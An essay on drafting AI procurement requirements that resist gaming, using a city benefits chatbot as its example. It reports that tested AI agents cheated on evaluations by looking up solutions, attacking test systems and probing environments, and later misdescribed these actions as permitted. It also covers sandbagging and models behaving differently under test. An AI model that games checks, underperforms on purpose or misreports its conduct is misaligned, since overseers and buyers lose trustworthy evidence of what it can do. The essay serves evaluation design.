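# Measurable behavioural requirements for AI systems that vendors cannot game

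## What a behavioural requirement is and why a test can be passed without meeting it

A behavioural requirement states what an AI system must or must not do, on which inputs and under which conditions, and how often it may fail. Public bodies and companies write such requirements when they buy AI systems, and regulators write them when they decide which systems to approve. Tests of whether a system meets them are gaining legal weight. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, points out that benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) will play a significant role under the European Union's AI Act in showing that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure.

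Suppose a city buys an assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. The city requires that at most 2% of the assistant's answers be materially wrong. A resident who is wrongly told that she does not qualify for housing support may never apply, and the city may have to answer for the mistake. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) describes an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about the airline's refund policy. The airline eventually had to honour the policy as the chatbot had stated it.

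### Why buyers specify behaviour

With conventional software, a buyer can in principle describe what each component should do and have engineers check the code against that description. A language model comes with no such description. Its developers write the learning procedure, and the model learns its behaviour from the training data. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) cites the researcher Kästner for the idea that the trained model is itself a specification learned from data. The learned behaviour can therefore be wrong even when the learning algorithm contains no error, in which case inspecting the code would not reveal the problem.

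Stoica and colleagues split a specification into a statement of what the task should accomplish and a way to verify a solution. The task "solve x³ − x = 0" includes both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. The instruction "Answer residents' questions about benefits" includes very little about what a good answer should accomplish or how to verify one.

One good answer doesn't prove much either. AI systems usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Subtle changes in a question's wording or formatting can also shift results significantly, according to work that Eriksson and colleagues review. Failures also cluster by topic, so an assistant may handle questions about state pensions almost perfectly but go wrong on those about parents who share custody.

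Its failure rate thus depends on who uses it and what they ask. "2% wrong" has no definite meaning until the city specifies the operating conditions, which are the users, inputs, languages, tools and settings to which the requirement applies. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* reports a similar view from another researcher, Berry, that the requirements specification of a learned system consists of the measures, their acceptable values and the contextual information behind those values.

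### Purpose, requirement, test and score

People often confuse four things when they talk about whether a system "passed". The city's purpose is that residents get the benefits they are entitled to. The written requirement is the 2% limit with its operating conditions. The test is a set of questions and a procedure for putting them to the assistant and marking the answers. The score is the result, such as 1.2% of answers wrong.

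Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a very similar set of levels from the social sciences: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the measuring instruments and the measurements. They want people to debate the definition separately from the instruments. Someone who cannot judge a scoring script, such as an experienced benefits adviser, can still notice that a definition leaves out something important.

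Something can go missing at every step down. Take the step from purpose to requirement. An assistant that replies "please contact the benefits office" to every question is never materially wrong, and it helps nobody. Requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system is for before anyone builds it, has a formula for this gap, which *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) takes from earlier work by Zave and Jackson:

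D, S ⊨ R

Here D stands for assumptions about the surrounding world, S for what the machine must do, and R for what the stakeholders want. D and S together should guarantee R. Zave and Jackson call R the "requirements" and S the "specification", but in the terms above, R is closer to the buyer's purpose and S to the behavioural requirement. If the city wrongly assumes that residents will type in their full circumstances, the assistant can fully satisfy S while R fails.

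A test of a requirement needs construct validity, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines it as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The paper's subtypes include content validity, which is whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the phenomenon, and ecological validity, which is whether they resemble real use. A test made of questions that city staff write in tidy English could lack both. The grader, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an output fails, may also apply a different standard from the requirement's.

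A system can also pass by luck. An acceptance test is the agreed test whose result decides whether the buyer must accept and pay for the system. It has an acceptance number, the largest number of failures in the test sample at which the system still passes. An assistant that gets 4% of residents' questions wrong will sometimes be tested on an easy sample and pass. Even when everyone involved is honest, the test carries two risks. The buyer's risk is the probability that a system too poor to accept passes, and the vendor's risk is the probability that a system good enough to accept fails.

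### What Goodhart's law claims

All of these gaps are there before anybody tries to exploit them. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to them once the score matters.

In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for control. A first-person account, reproduced unsigned in the blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

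The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which was about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is catchier than Goodhart's original wording, but it is also a stronger claim. A version of Goodhart's own sentence in *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) is stronger too, because it omits "tend to" and has the regularity collapse outright. The defensible claim is the more modest one that a measure which tracked a goal while nobody used it as a target will tend to track the goal less well once somebody does. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the claim leaves open how much less well the measure will track the goal and whether the goal itself will suffer.

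Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model a regulator who cannot observe the goal, observes a proxy instead, and permits whatever reaches a threshold on the proxy. This is an acceptance test in all but name. They distinguish four mechanisms by which the proxy and the goal come apart:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. If the city picks the best-scoring of eight bidders, the winner is probably good and probably also lucky.
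- Extremal: pressure pushes systems into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. An assistant tuned for almost no errors may get there by declining most questions.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. If the city pays for training on exam-style questions, the score stops saying much about ordinary ones.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals acts on the measure, as a vendor might who wants to be paid.

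The first of these, on their account, is unavoidable for any inexact measure.

A score can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the true quality and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. Optimisation can then be modelled as considering only systems with M above a rising threshold m. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimisation depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful.

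Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that G and ξ are independent. When both follow a bell curve, with variances a and b (a being the larger) and covariance c, average quality above the bar is approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, that comes to 0.8m. Quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly than the score does. Among the systems above the bar, however, the correlation between score and quality shrinks to zero, so the score gradually becomes useless for ranking the best ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy, where large discrepancies accompany low quality and average quality falls towards its minimum as the score climbs. A leaked answer key creates roughly this kind of discrepancy, since it can give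 a poor system a perfect mark. The theorems describe limits and a real pass mark is finite, so they are better used as a guide to which errors a buyer should fear than as a forecast.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, however, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants repeatedly checked their models against one hidden set of data, but a second set, used only once, determined the final ranking. They therefore had a strong reason not to overfit to the first set. A vendor whose payment depends on a test it knows well has an incentive to overfit to that test.

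### How a score can rise while the purpose goes unserved

In procurement there are six main routes.

Contamination is the presence of test cases or their answers in the data used to train or tune a system. It is often accidental, since developers gather training text from the web in bulk and published tests are on the web too. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which only 9 of 30 models came with a report on overlap between training and test data. If the city takes its test questions from its own public help pages, all of those questions and their answers may already be in the assistant's training data.

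Test-targeted optimisation means tuning a system to score well on a known test without a matching improvement in use. A vendor can do this even if no test cases have leaked. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes researchers who over time build models that exploit artefacts of the test data. A vendor that learns that half the city's questions concern housing can improve the housing answers and leave those on disability benefits as they were.

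A vendor can pass with even less effort by choosing which runs or versions to report. Suppose a substandard version of the assistant has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the vendor tests ten such versions, their results are independent, and it shows the city only the best one, its chance of a pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

A model can also exploit a gap in an automated scoring system to score highly without fulfilling the spirit of the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "grader gaming". For example, the city's grading program might pass any answer that cites a regulation, and the assistant might come to cite one every time, whether or not the citation is correct. The paper treats separately cases where a model finds information that gives the solution away, for instance by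 searching the web during the test.

A system may also behave differently when it is tested. Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is probably being tested, and a vendor can also deliberately build a system to change its behaviour under test. The assistant might check each rule carefully when a question reads like an exam but skip the check when a resident types in a hurry. Regulators also have to worry about deliberate underperformance on a test, which Eriksson and colleagues describe as "sandbagging". A developer might use it to hide a model's dangerous capabilities from a regulator.

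Finally, the vendor can supply a different version from the one tested. For example, the city could approve one model in March, and the vendor could switch residents to a cheaper one by June.

### Vendor, model or accident

An inflated test score can have different causes. In vendor gaming, people deliberately inflate the score by training on the test cases, hiding bad runs or swapping the model. In specification gaming, the AI system itself meets the letter of a task or its scoring rule but defeats its purpose, and the vendor may not know. In innocent overfitting, nobody exploits the test. A team may repeatedly change the system and keep whatever improves the test result, until the system fits the peculiarities of that test. Or the data may contain a shortcut that no one noticed. Eriksson and colleagues recount the case of an X-ray model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned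 to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Its performance dropped by over 20% when the images that showed drains were removed.

Training on a stolen test may be fraud, whereas an overfitted assistant may be only a defective product, and a court would probably treat them very differently. The difference matters much less for what the score means. NIST's *Background*, a companion page to Hamin and Edelman's post from the same US standards institute, applies this reasoning to models. It bases measurement validity on whether the evaluator's intent was breached and does not try to establish what the model understood. It adds that loopholes penalise models that follow their instructions more closely. Loopholes penalise honest vendors too, because an honest bidder loses to one with a leaked test, whether or not the leak was deliberate.

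This is why one safeguard can often work against all of them. A held-out test uses cases kept out of the system's training and tuning. A secret test also withholds the cases, and sometimes the method or timing, from the vendor. Fresh questions expose an assistant that has memorised the old ones, regardless of who caused it to memorise them.

The rules of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark for AI agents, separate blame from detection. Its *leaderboard integrity update* uses "cheating" only for submitters who alter the benchmark or give their agent task-specific information, and the maintainers remove those submissions. Where the model found the loophole, only the affected trial scores zero. But every submitter must provide the full record of each passing trial, whoever might be at fault. That seems sensible, since some of those caught said it was an accident.

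Safeguards against overfitting only partly protect against deliberate cheating. New test questions do not stop a vendor from swapping the model after the test. A vendor who means to cheat will also study the safeguards and work around them, which does not happen with overfitting.

### What "cannot game" can mean

No requirement is impossible for vendors to game. Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that metrics are useful but that their nature makes some forms of distortion unavoidable. A buyer can reasonably settle for a requirement that costs the vendor more to game than to meet, or one where the buyer is likely to detect gaming.

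The two conditions trade off against each other. Let C be what it costs the vendor to meet the requirement honestly, K what it costs to game the test, p the chance of getting caught and L the loss if that happens. Gaming does not pay when

K + pL > C

Suppose honest compliance costs the benefits vendor $300,000, gaming costs $50,000, and the city would catch gaming one time in four. Gaming then costs more than compliance on average only if the vendor loses more than $1 million when caught. If the city raises its chance of detection to one in two, that threshold falls to $500,000. A secret test makes gaming more expensive, and checks after delivery make detection more likely.

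This calculation assumes that the vendor weighs up the contract. Penalties do not deter innocent overfitting, and an AI system does not weigh up the contract, so in those cases deterrence works only indirectly, by giving the vendor a reason to look for the problem first. The calculation also assumes that the buyer wants to know whether the requirement has been met. *Goodhart's law* notes that authorities who have set a target often feel an incentive to show that it has been met, and may hold back when they see the regulated party manipulating the outcome. The official who championed the assistant is in much the same position, which is one argument for a third-party evaluator, a tester that is neither the vendor nor the buyer.

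## How AI tests have been gamed

Nearly all the evidence on gaming comes from public benchmarks and from tests that laboratories and government institutes run on general-purpose models. Buyers rarely publish the results of their acceptance tests. A developer on a public leaderboard competes for reputation and sales, while a vendor facing an acceptance test is trying to secure a specific payment, so the rates below don't apply directly to the city's benefits assistant. The evidence does show which methods of gaming work and how large their effects can be.

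### Test questions in the training data

The most direct evidence of contamination comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), by the research group GAIR, which calls the problem "benchleaking". The researchers examined four base models, which are models that have been trained on a large amount of text but not yet trained to be assistants.

Earlier detection methods relied on weaker signs, such as a model completing a test question after seeing the first half. The GAIR researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, the usual way to test a base model, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They checked whether the extra text contained other questions from the same benchmark.

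The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all the options or context that belonged to it, and the reference answer together. They ignored differences in spacing and capital letters but did not accept paraphrases or different programs that solved the same problem. They also excluded anything already in the prompt.

The four models differed widely in how much of the 20 benchmarks they reproduced. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, along with their reference solutions. In one exercise it copied the original's misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

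The researchers then recalculated every score with the leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, the DeepSeek model lost 1.5, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3.

The adjusted score is a penalty, not an estimate of true ability. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.66 because almost every item had leaked, though the model could presumably have solved many of them without having seen them. The method also misses many leaks. HumanEval+ has largely the same programming problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests, yet ERNIE reproduced only 6% of it under the strict rule, probably because the reference solutions differ. The method would find no leakage in a model trained on reworded test questions. The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone at Baidu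 put the questions in the training data on purpose.

### How a faulty test rewards leakage

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination affects a test that people rely on for purchasing decisions. In each of its 500 tasks, drawn from open-source software projects, the model receives a bug report or change request and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests, which it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after experts had removed many faulty tasks from an earlier version. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that its scores soon appeared regularly in launch posts, sales decks and companies' adoption plans.

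On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One problem was leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorised. All three reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. In one case, Google's model did so when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no labels for individual tasks. Ganhotra criticises this because outsiders need those labels to calculate a cleaned-up score.

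The other reason was that many tests were wrong. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. They found serious faults in 59% of the tasks. Some tests passed only code that used a particular function name, which the task description never mentioned. Others checked for bug fixes that the description left out. The 59% figure is not the fault rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a strong model often failed.

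These two problems make each other worse. If a test requires something that the task never states, a competent engineer working only from the description will fail it, while a model that remembers the original fix will pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that appears in the software's later release notes but that the task did not explicitly call for. The 59% works out at about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that had not memorised the fixes would have struggled to score much above 84%. The leading score at the time was 80.9%, close enough to that limit that a few extra points could easily reflect memory.

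OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the tasks were broken and the best model still passed them. Lax tests that accept incomplete fixes could account for many of these passes. For the rest, the model must have either guessed an unstated requirement correctly or had some prior knowledge of it.

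### Tuning to a familiar test

Test-targeted optimisation is harder to prove than leakage. Researchers can identify a copied question by matching it word for word, but this doesn't work when a model has been trained on thousands of similar questions. Instead, they change the test slightly and check whether the model's score drops.

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, alters 89 coding tasks from an existing benchmark called DeepSWE. It changes the requirements or the starting code, for instance by demanding lowercase filenames, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were kept out of the public projects involved, to limit contamination.

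The GAIR researchers reran the comparison on two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 83.8% and 68.0%, a drop of 15.8 points.

These drops suggest tuning but don't prove it, because an extra requirement can make a task harder for anyone, including a model that has never seen the original. Separating the two effects would require a control group, such as human programmers who attempt both versions or a model that finished training before DeepSWE existed. If the control group also lost ten points, most of the drop would not be due to tuning. The distinction matters a little less to a buyer, because a system whose performance falls that far after a minor rule change is risky whatever the reason.

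Terminal-Bench grades AI agents with tests that they can't see. Schaeffer and Räuker reported in November 2026 that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules found only in those hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying the original rule.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the experiment with one attempt per task. The newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Its instructions set no vocal ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden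 test checks.

Some of the 34 may be good guesses, since choral voices have conventional ranges that a model could supply from general training data without having seen any test, and an automatic judge did the counting. But guessing doesn't explain the gap between the two models very well, and it explains even less why the newer model kept following a rule after the task had changed to contradict it. The content of the hidden tests seems to have somehow reached the training process. If so, this is contamination as well as tuning, even though the tests were designed to be kept from the model.

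### Choosing which result to show

A vendor can game a test without touching the training data by publishing only its best result. The best-known case is on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental chat version that differed from the model people could download.

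If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would, on average, be about two standard errors above the true value. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in a single score. The variants did differ, so part of the winner's lead was probably real, but a buyer who sees only the winning score cannot tell how much.

Meta also seems to have mixed models across benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is one former executive's recollection, though hardly a self-serving one. The practice would be a serious problem for the city, because a vendor could truthfully report accuracy from one version and speed from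 another when no version on offer has both.

Vendors can take selection further by reporting results on tests that only they can see. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, which included a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI did not disclose what the benchmark contained or who had checked it, and gave no results for rival models. The score may well be accurate, but buyers can't verify it or compare it with those of other vendors' models.

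### Paying for the test and seeing it early

In December 2024 OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly by citing its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from expert mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3 was released, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems.

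OpenAI's undisclosed funding of the test limited what outsiders could infer from its score. Readers of the announcement didn't know about the funding, so they couldn't discount the result or ask for a check on problems that OpenAI had never had. Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They present no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and somebody has to pay expert mathematicians. A written agreement and an early disclosure would have taken almost no effort and would have made the same score much more convincing.

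### Models that take the shortcut themselves

In the cases so far, people or training data inflated the score. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and using tools, can also find ways around a test themselves. This is called specification gaming, and in 2026 several groups measured how often it happens.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its figures in July 2026 in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters (a flag) by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated computer system. The rules state which systems the model may attack. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut. Typical examples are looking up published solutions online and attacking the testing system itself.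 The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the analysis attempted to cheat. Across 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These figures count attempts, many of which may have gained nothing. AISI treats them as lower bounds because the automated monitor that detected the attempts may miss some. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and suspects that the details of training matter more than raw ability.

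Asking the models afterwards didn't help much. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the forbidden step. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It says that, to its knowledge, it has missed no successful cheating, though it more or less concedes that it can't know about cases it failed to catch.

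*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the security company Dreadnode, examined how far instructions can reduce cheating. The researchers ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a public set of similar flag-finding challenges. Each model attempted every task three times, once with no instruction about cheating, once with a standard instruction to solve the task legitimately, and once with a severe instruction that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The researchers audited 1,518 records using a judging model and a pattern-matching program, with human review of the remaining disagreements.

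| Instruction | Tasks with a cheating attempt | Passes | Passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 78 (37.1%) |
| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 30 (14.7%) |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 11 (5.9%) |

The standard row covers 21 models because one model's run under that instruction was invalid. The severe instruction greatly reduced cheating, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. The remaining cheating relied less on web searches and more on probing the test environment. In a blog post about the study, Kouremetis (2026) adds that four models cheated more under an instruction not to. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 30% of tasks with no instruction, 70% with the standard one and none with the severe one. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so such swings partly reflect chance.

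The headline figure of 37.1% comes from runs with no instruction in place, when the models had web search tools and no rule against looking up a solution. Looking one up could reasonably be considered an acceptable use of those tools, and an employer might even welcome it. The figure is still a fair measure of how far the scores misrepresent hacking skill, the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

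Kouremetis and colleagues also calculate how much cheating inflated each model's score. With no instruction, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but only two of them cleanly, so they calculate that cheating inflated its score fivefold. Under the standard instruction, the same model solved nine tasks cleanly, so it apparently could do most of the tasks and had cheated because a shortcut was available. Across all the models, clean passes rose from 132 to 174 with an instruction. A cheated pass therefore leaves the buyer without evidence of whether a system can do the task, but clear rules recover some of that evidence with little effort.

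Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. Before the Dreadnode study, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found cheating in about 0.3% of its Cybench logs, a hundredth of Dreadnode's rate without instructions. Dreadnode counted failed attempts as well as successes, used a broader definition and gave no warning in its first condition. Rates varied even among the models that Kouremetis and colleagues tested with no instruction. DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed no tasks, never attempted to cheat, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 65.2% of tasks. A cheating rate means very little without the rules, tools and definition used to measure it. Differences between models under the same conditions are more useful. Under the severe instruction, six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, made no attempt to cheat, while Grok 4.20 attempted it on 43.5% of tasks. That gap is large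 enough to affect which system a buyer should choose.

Hacking challenges are also unusually likely to encourage cheating, since the model's task is to break into things. An assistant that answers questions about housing support has fewer shortcuts, but it may still be able to search the web, access the city's files and learn which answers the grading program scores highly.

### Evidence that gaming is limited

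Despite these cases, there is good evidence that developers seldom misreport what they measured. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs of the same models. Most of the reported scores closely matched, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement was rare. The comparison can't reveal contamination, because Epoch AI used the same questions, and a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well in both sets of runs.

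In December 2025 Epoch AI looked for signs that developers optimise for the benchmarks they choose to report, and found nothing statistically significant. The strength of this evidence against gaming depends on what the test could have detected.

To spot an inflated score, an analyst needs some idea of what the score should have been. One way to get it is the framework of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint paper by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that Google DeepMind paid for. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

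score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b controls how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. After fitting these quantities to all the data, an analyst can compare each actual score with the predicted one.

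In this comparison, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers optimise for different things. The difference could simply mean that Anthropic worked harder on coding, which its customers would want.

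If α_b is 1 and a model's capability, C_m, is one unit above a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 73%. If the developer tunes for that one benchmark and the tuning is worth half a unit, the score rises to 82%, and the nine-point gap might show up. If the developer tunes equally for every benchmark in the data, the estimate of C_m rises by half a unit and the gap disappears. Much the same happens if all developers tune for the same benchmark, because the benchmark then looks easier. This kind of method can therefore detect only uneven tuning.

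It also works only if the unevenness is fairly large. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will score within about five and a half points of that figure 19 times out of 20. Ho and colleagues had an average of about seven scores per model. A developer that gained two or three points on its favourite benchmarks would be very hard to distinguish from one that was lucky.

Leading developers probably rarely inflate selected public scores by a large amount, but modest or across-the-board inflation could be common without anyone having shown it. The two models in the GAIR study that lost less than two points are consistent with this, as is the low level of overfitting in the Kaggle competitions. But a developer that reports on dozens of benchmarks gains little from gaming any one of them, while the benefits vendor has a single test to pass and so has more to gain from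 gaming it.

### What this means for the person writing the requirement

Contamination rules out a minimum score on a well-known benchmark, the easiest requirement to write. The score may reflect memorised answers, and the questions have little to do with benefits. The city's own 2% limit should apply to questions that were not public when the vendor finished training the assistant.

The problem seen in the altered coding tasks and the Kimi experiment could also arise in benefits work, where rates and income limits change regularly. An assistant that learned last year's threshold may keep applying it after the city has supplied the new one, just as Kimi K3.1 Pro kept applying a hidden rule that the edited task contradicted. The operating conditions should therefore say that the 2% limit also applies to questions about recently changed rules, so that a vendor can't meet it by improving only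 the answers to familiar questions.

SWE-bench Verified shows why the city must put everything that counts as a failure in the written requirement. If the requirement doesn't say that an answer must name a particular form, but graders mark answers wrong for leaving it out, an honest vendor fails and one with inside knowledge passes. The city can still keep the test questions secret.

The wording of a requirement can permit selective reporting. "The vendor shall demonstrate an error rate of at most 2%" allows the vendor to try as many versions as it likes and demonstrate the best. The requirement should identify the one version that residents will use, count every official run of it, and apply all the limits on accuracy, speed and refusals to that same version. The FrontierMath affair suggests also asking every bidder who paid for any test it cites and who saw the questions beforehand.

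To address specification gaming, the requirement has to cover how the assistant reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. The city could write that the assistant must work out its answers from the current rules and the resident's circumstances, and that a correct answer taken from the test materials counts as a failure. Dreadnode's results suggest also giving the assistant this instruction in specific terms, since it takes little effort to add and removes most of the problem. To catch the remaining cases, the city needs a record of what the assistant did on each question. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) offers another check that suits a benefits office. It lets coding agents see tests of individual features but holds back tests that combine those features as real use would. The city could publish sample questions on housing support and on disability benefits, and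 keep questions about residents who claim both for the real test.

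## Turning an aim into a statement that can be tested

A contract can bind the vendor to a behaviour or to a score. The city might write either of these sentences about its benefits assistant:

- "The assistant shall score at least 98% on the City's benefits test."
- "At most 2% of the assistant's answers to residents' questions shall be materially wrong. The City will use a test to judge whether the assistant meets this limit."

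An assistant that has memorised the test satisfies the first sentence. If it then misinforms residents, the vendor can say it delivered what the city ordered. Under the second sentence, the vendor has broken its promise, because the promise covers residents' questions and the test is only evidence of how well the assistant answers them.

The second wording doesn't stop a vendor from tuning for the test, since payment still depends on the result, but it leaves the vendor no excuse for doing so. It also burdens honest vendors. Nobody can watch the assistant answer every question that residents might ask, so vendors must make a promise when anyone can only estimate whether they have kept it. Many would understandably prefer a fixed score on a known test. The city can partly address this concern by describing the questions precisely enough that a vendor could build a similar test without seeing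 the city's.

### The harm, the questions and the unit

Drafting starts with the harm to prevent or the benefit to secure. For the city, the harm is that residents miss money they are entitled to or claim money they must later repay. Writing this down first settles many later arguments about which errors matter. For example, a wrong phone number matters if the resident needs it to meet a deadline, while a misspelt street name probably doesn't.

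The statement also needs to define the inputs and the operating conditions. If it says only "typical benefits questions", the vendor can dispute every failure by calling the question untypical. A sampling rule is much safer, for example "questions drawn at random from those that residents put to the benefits phone line and inbox in the past 12 months". People type to a chatbot differently from how they talk to an adviser, so the city should switch to sampling from the assistant's own logs once it has some. For exclusions, Shumaker's *The AI Benchmark*, a law firm's guide to testing clauses, suggests excluding downtime from causes outside the supplier's control, unless such conditions are frequent and expected. By the same reasoning, the city can keep questions from residents who leave out half the facts in the test, because a benefits office gets such questions every day.

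The third step is to define the unit that passes or fails. It could be a sentence, an answer, a conversation or a completed task, and the choice can change the failure rate greatly. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, clinicians checked each of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found hallucinations, which are statements that the source material doesn't support, in 1.47% of them. If every note had 20 sentences and hallucinations occurred independently, about 26% of notes would contain at least one. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1.47% rate to a hospital that needs to know how many notes contain a hallucination.

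Counting small units also encourages padding. If the city limited the share of wrong sentences, a vendor could improve its result by having the assistant add a few harmless sentences to every reply. The city therefore counts answers, treating everything the assistant tells a resident about one enquiry as a single answer.

### What counts as a failure, and who decides

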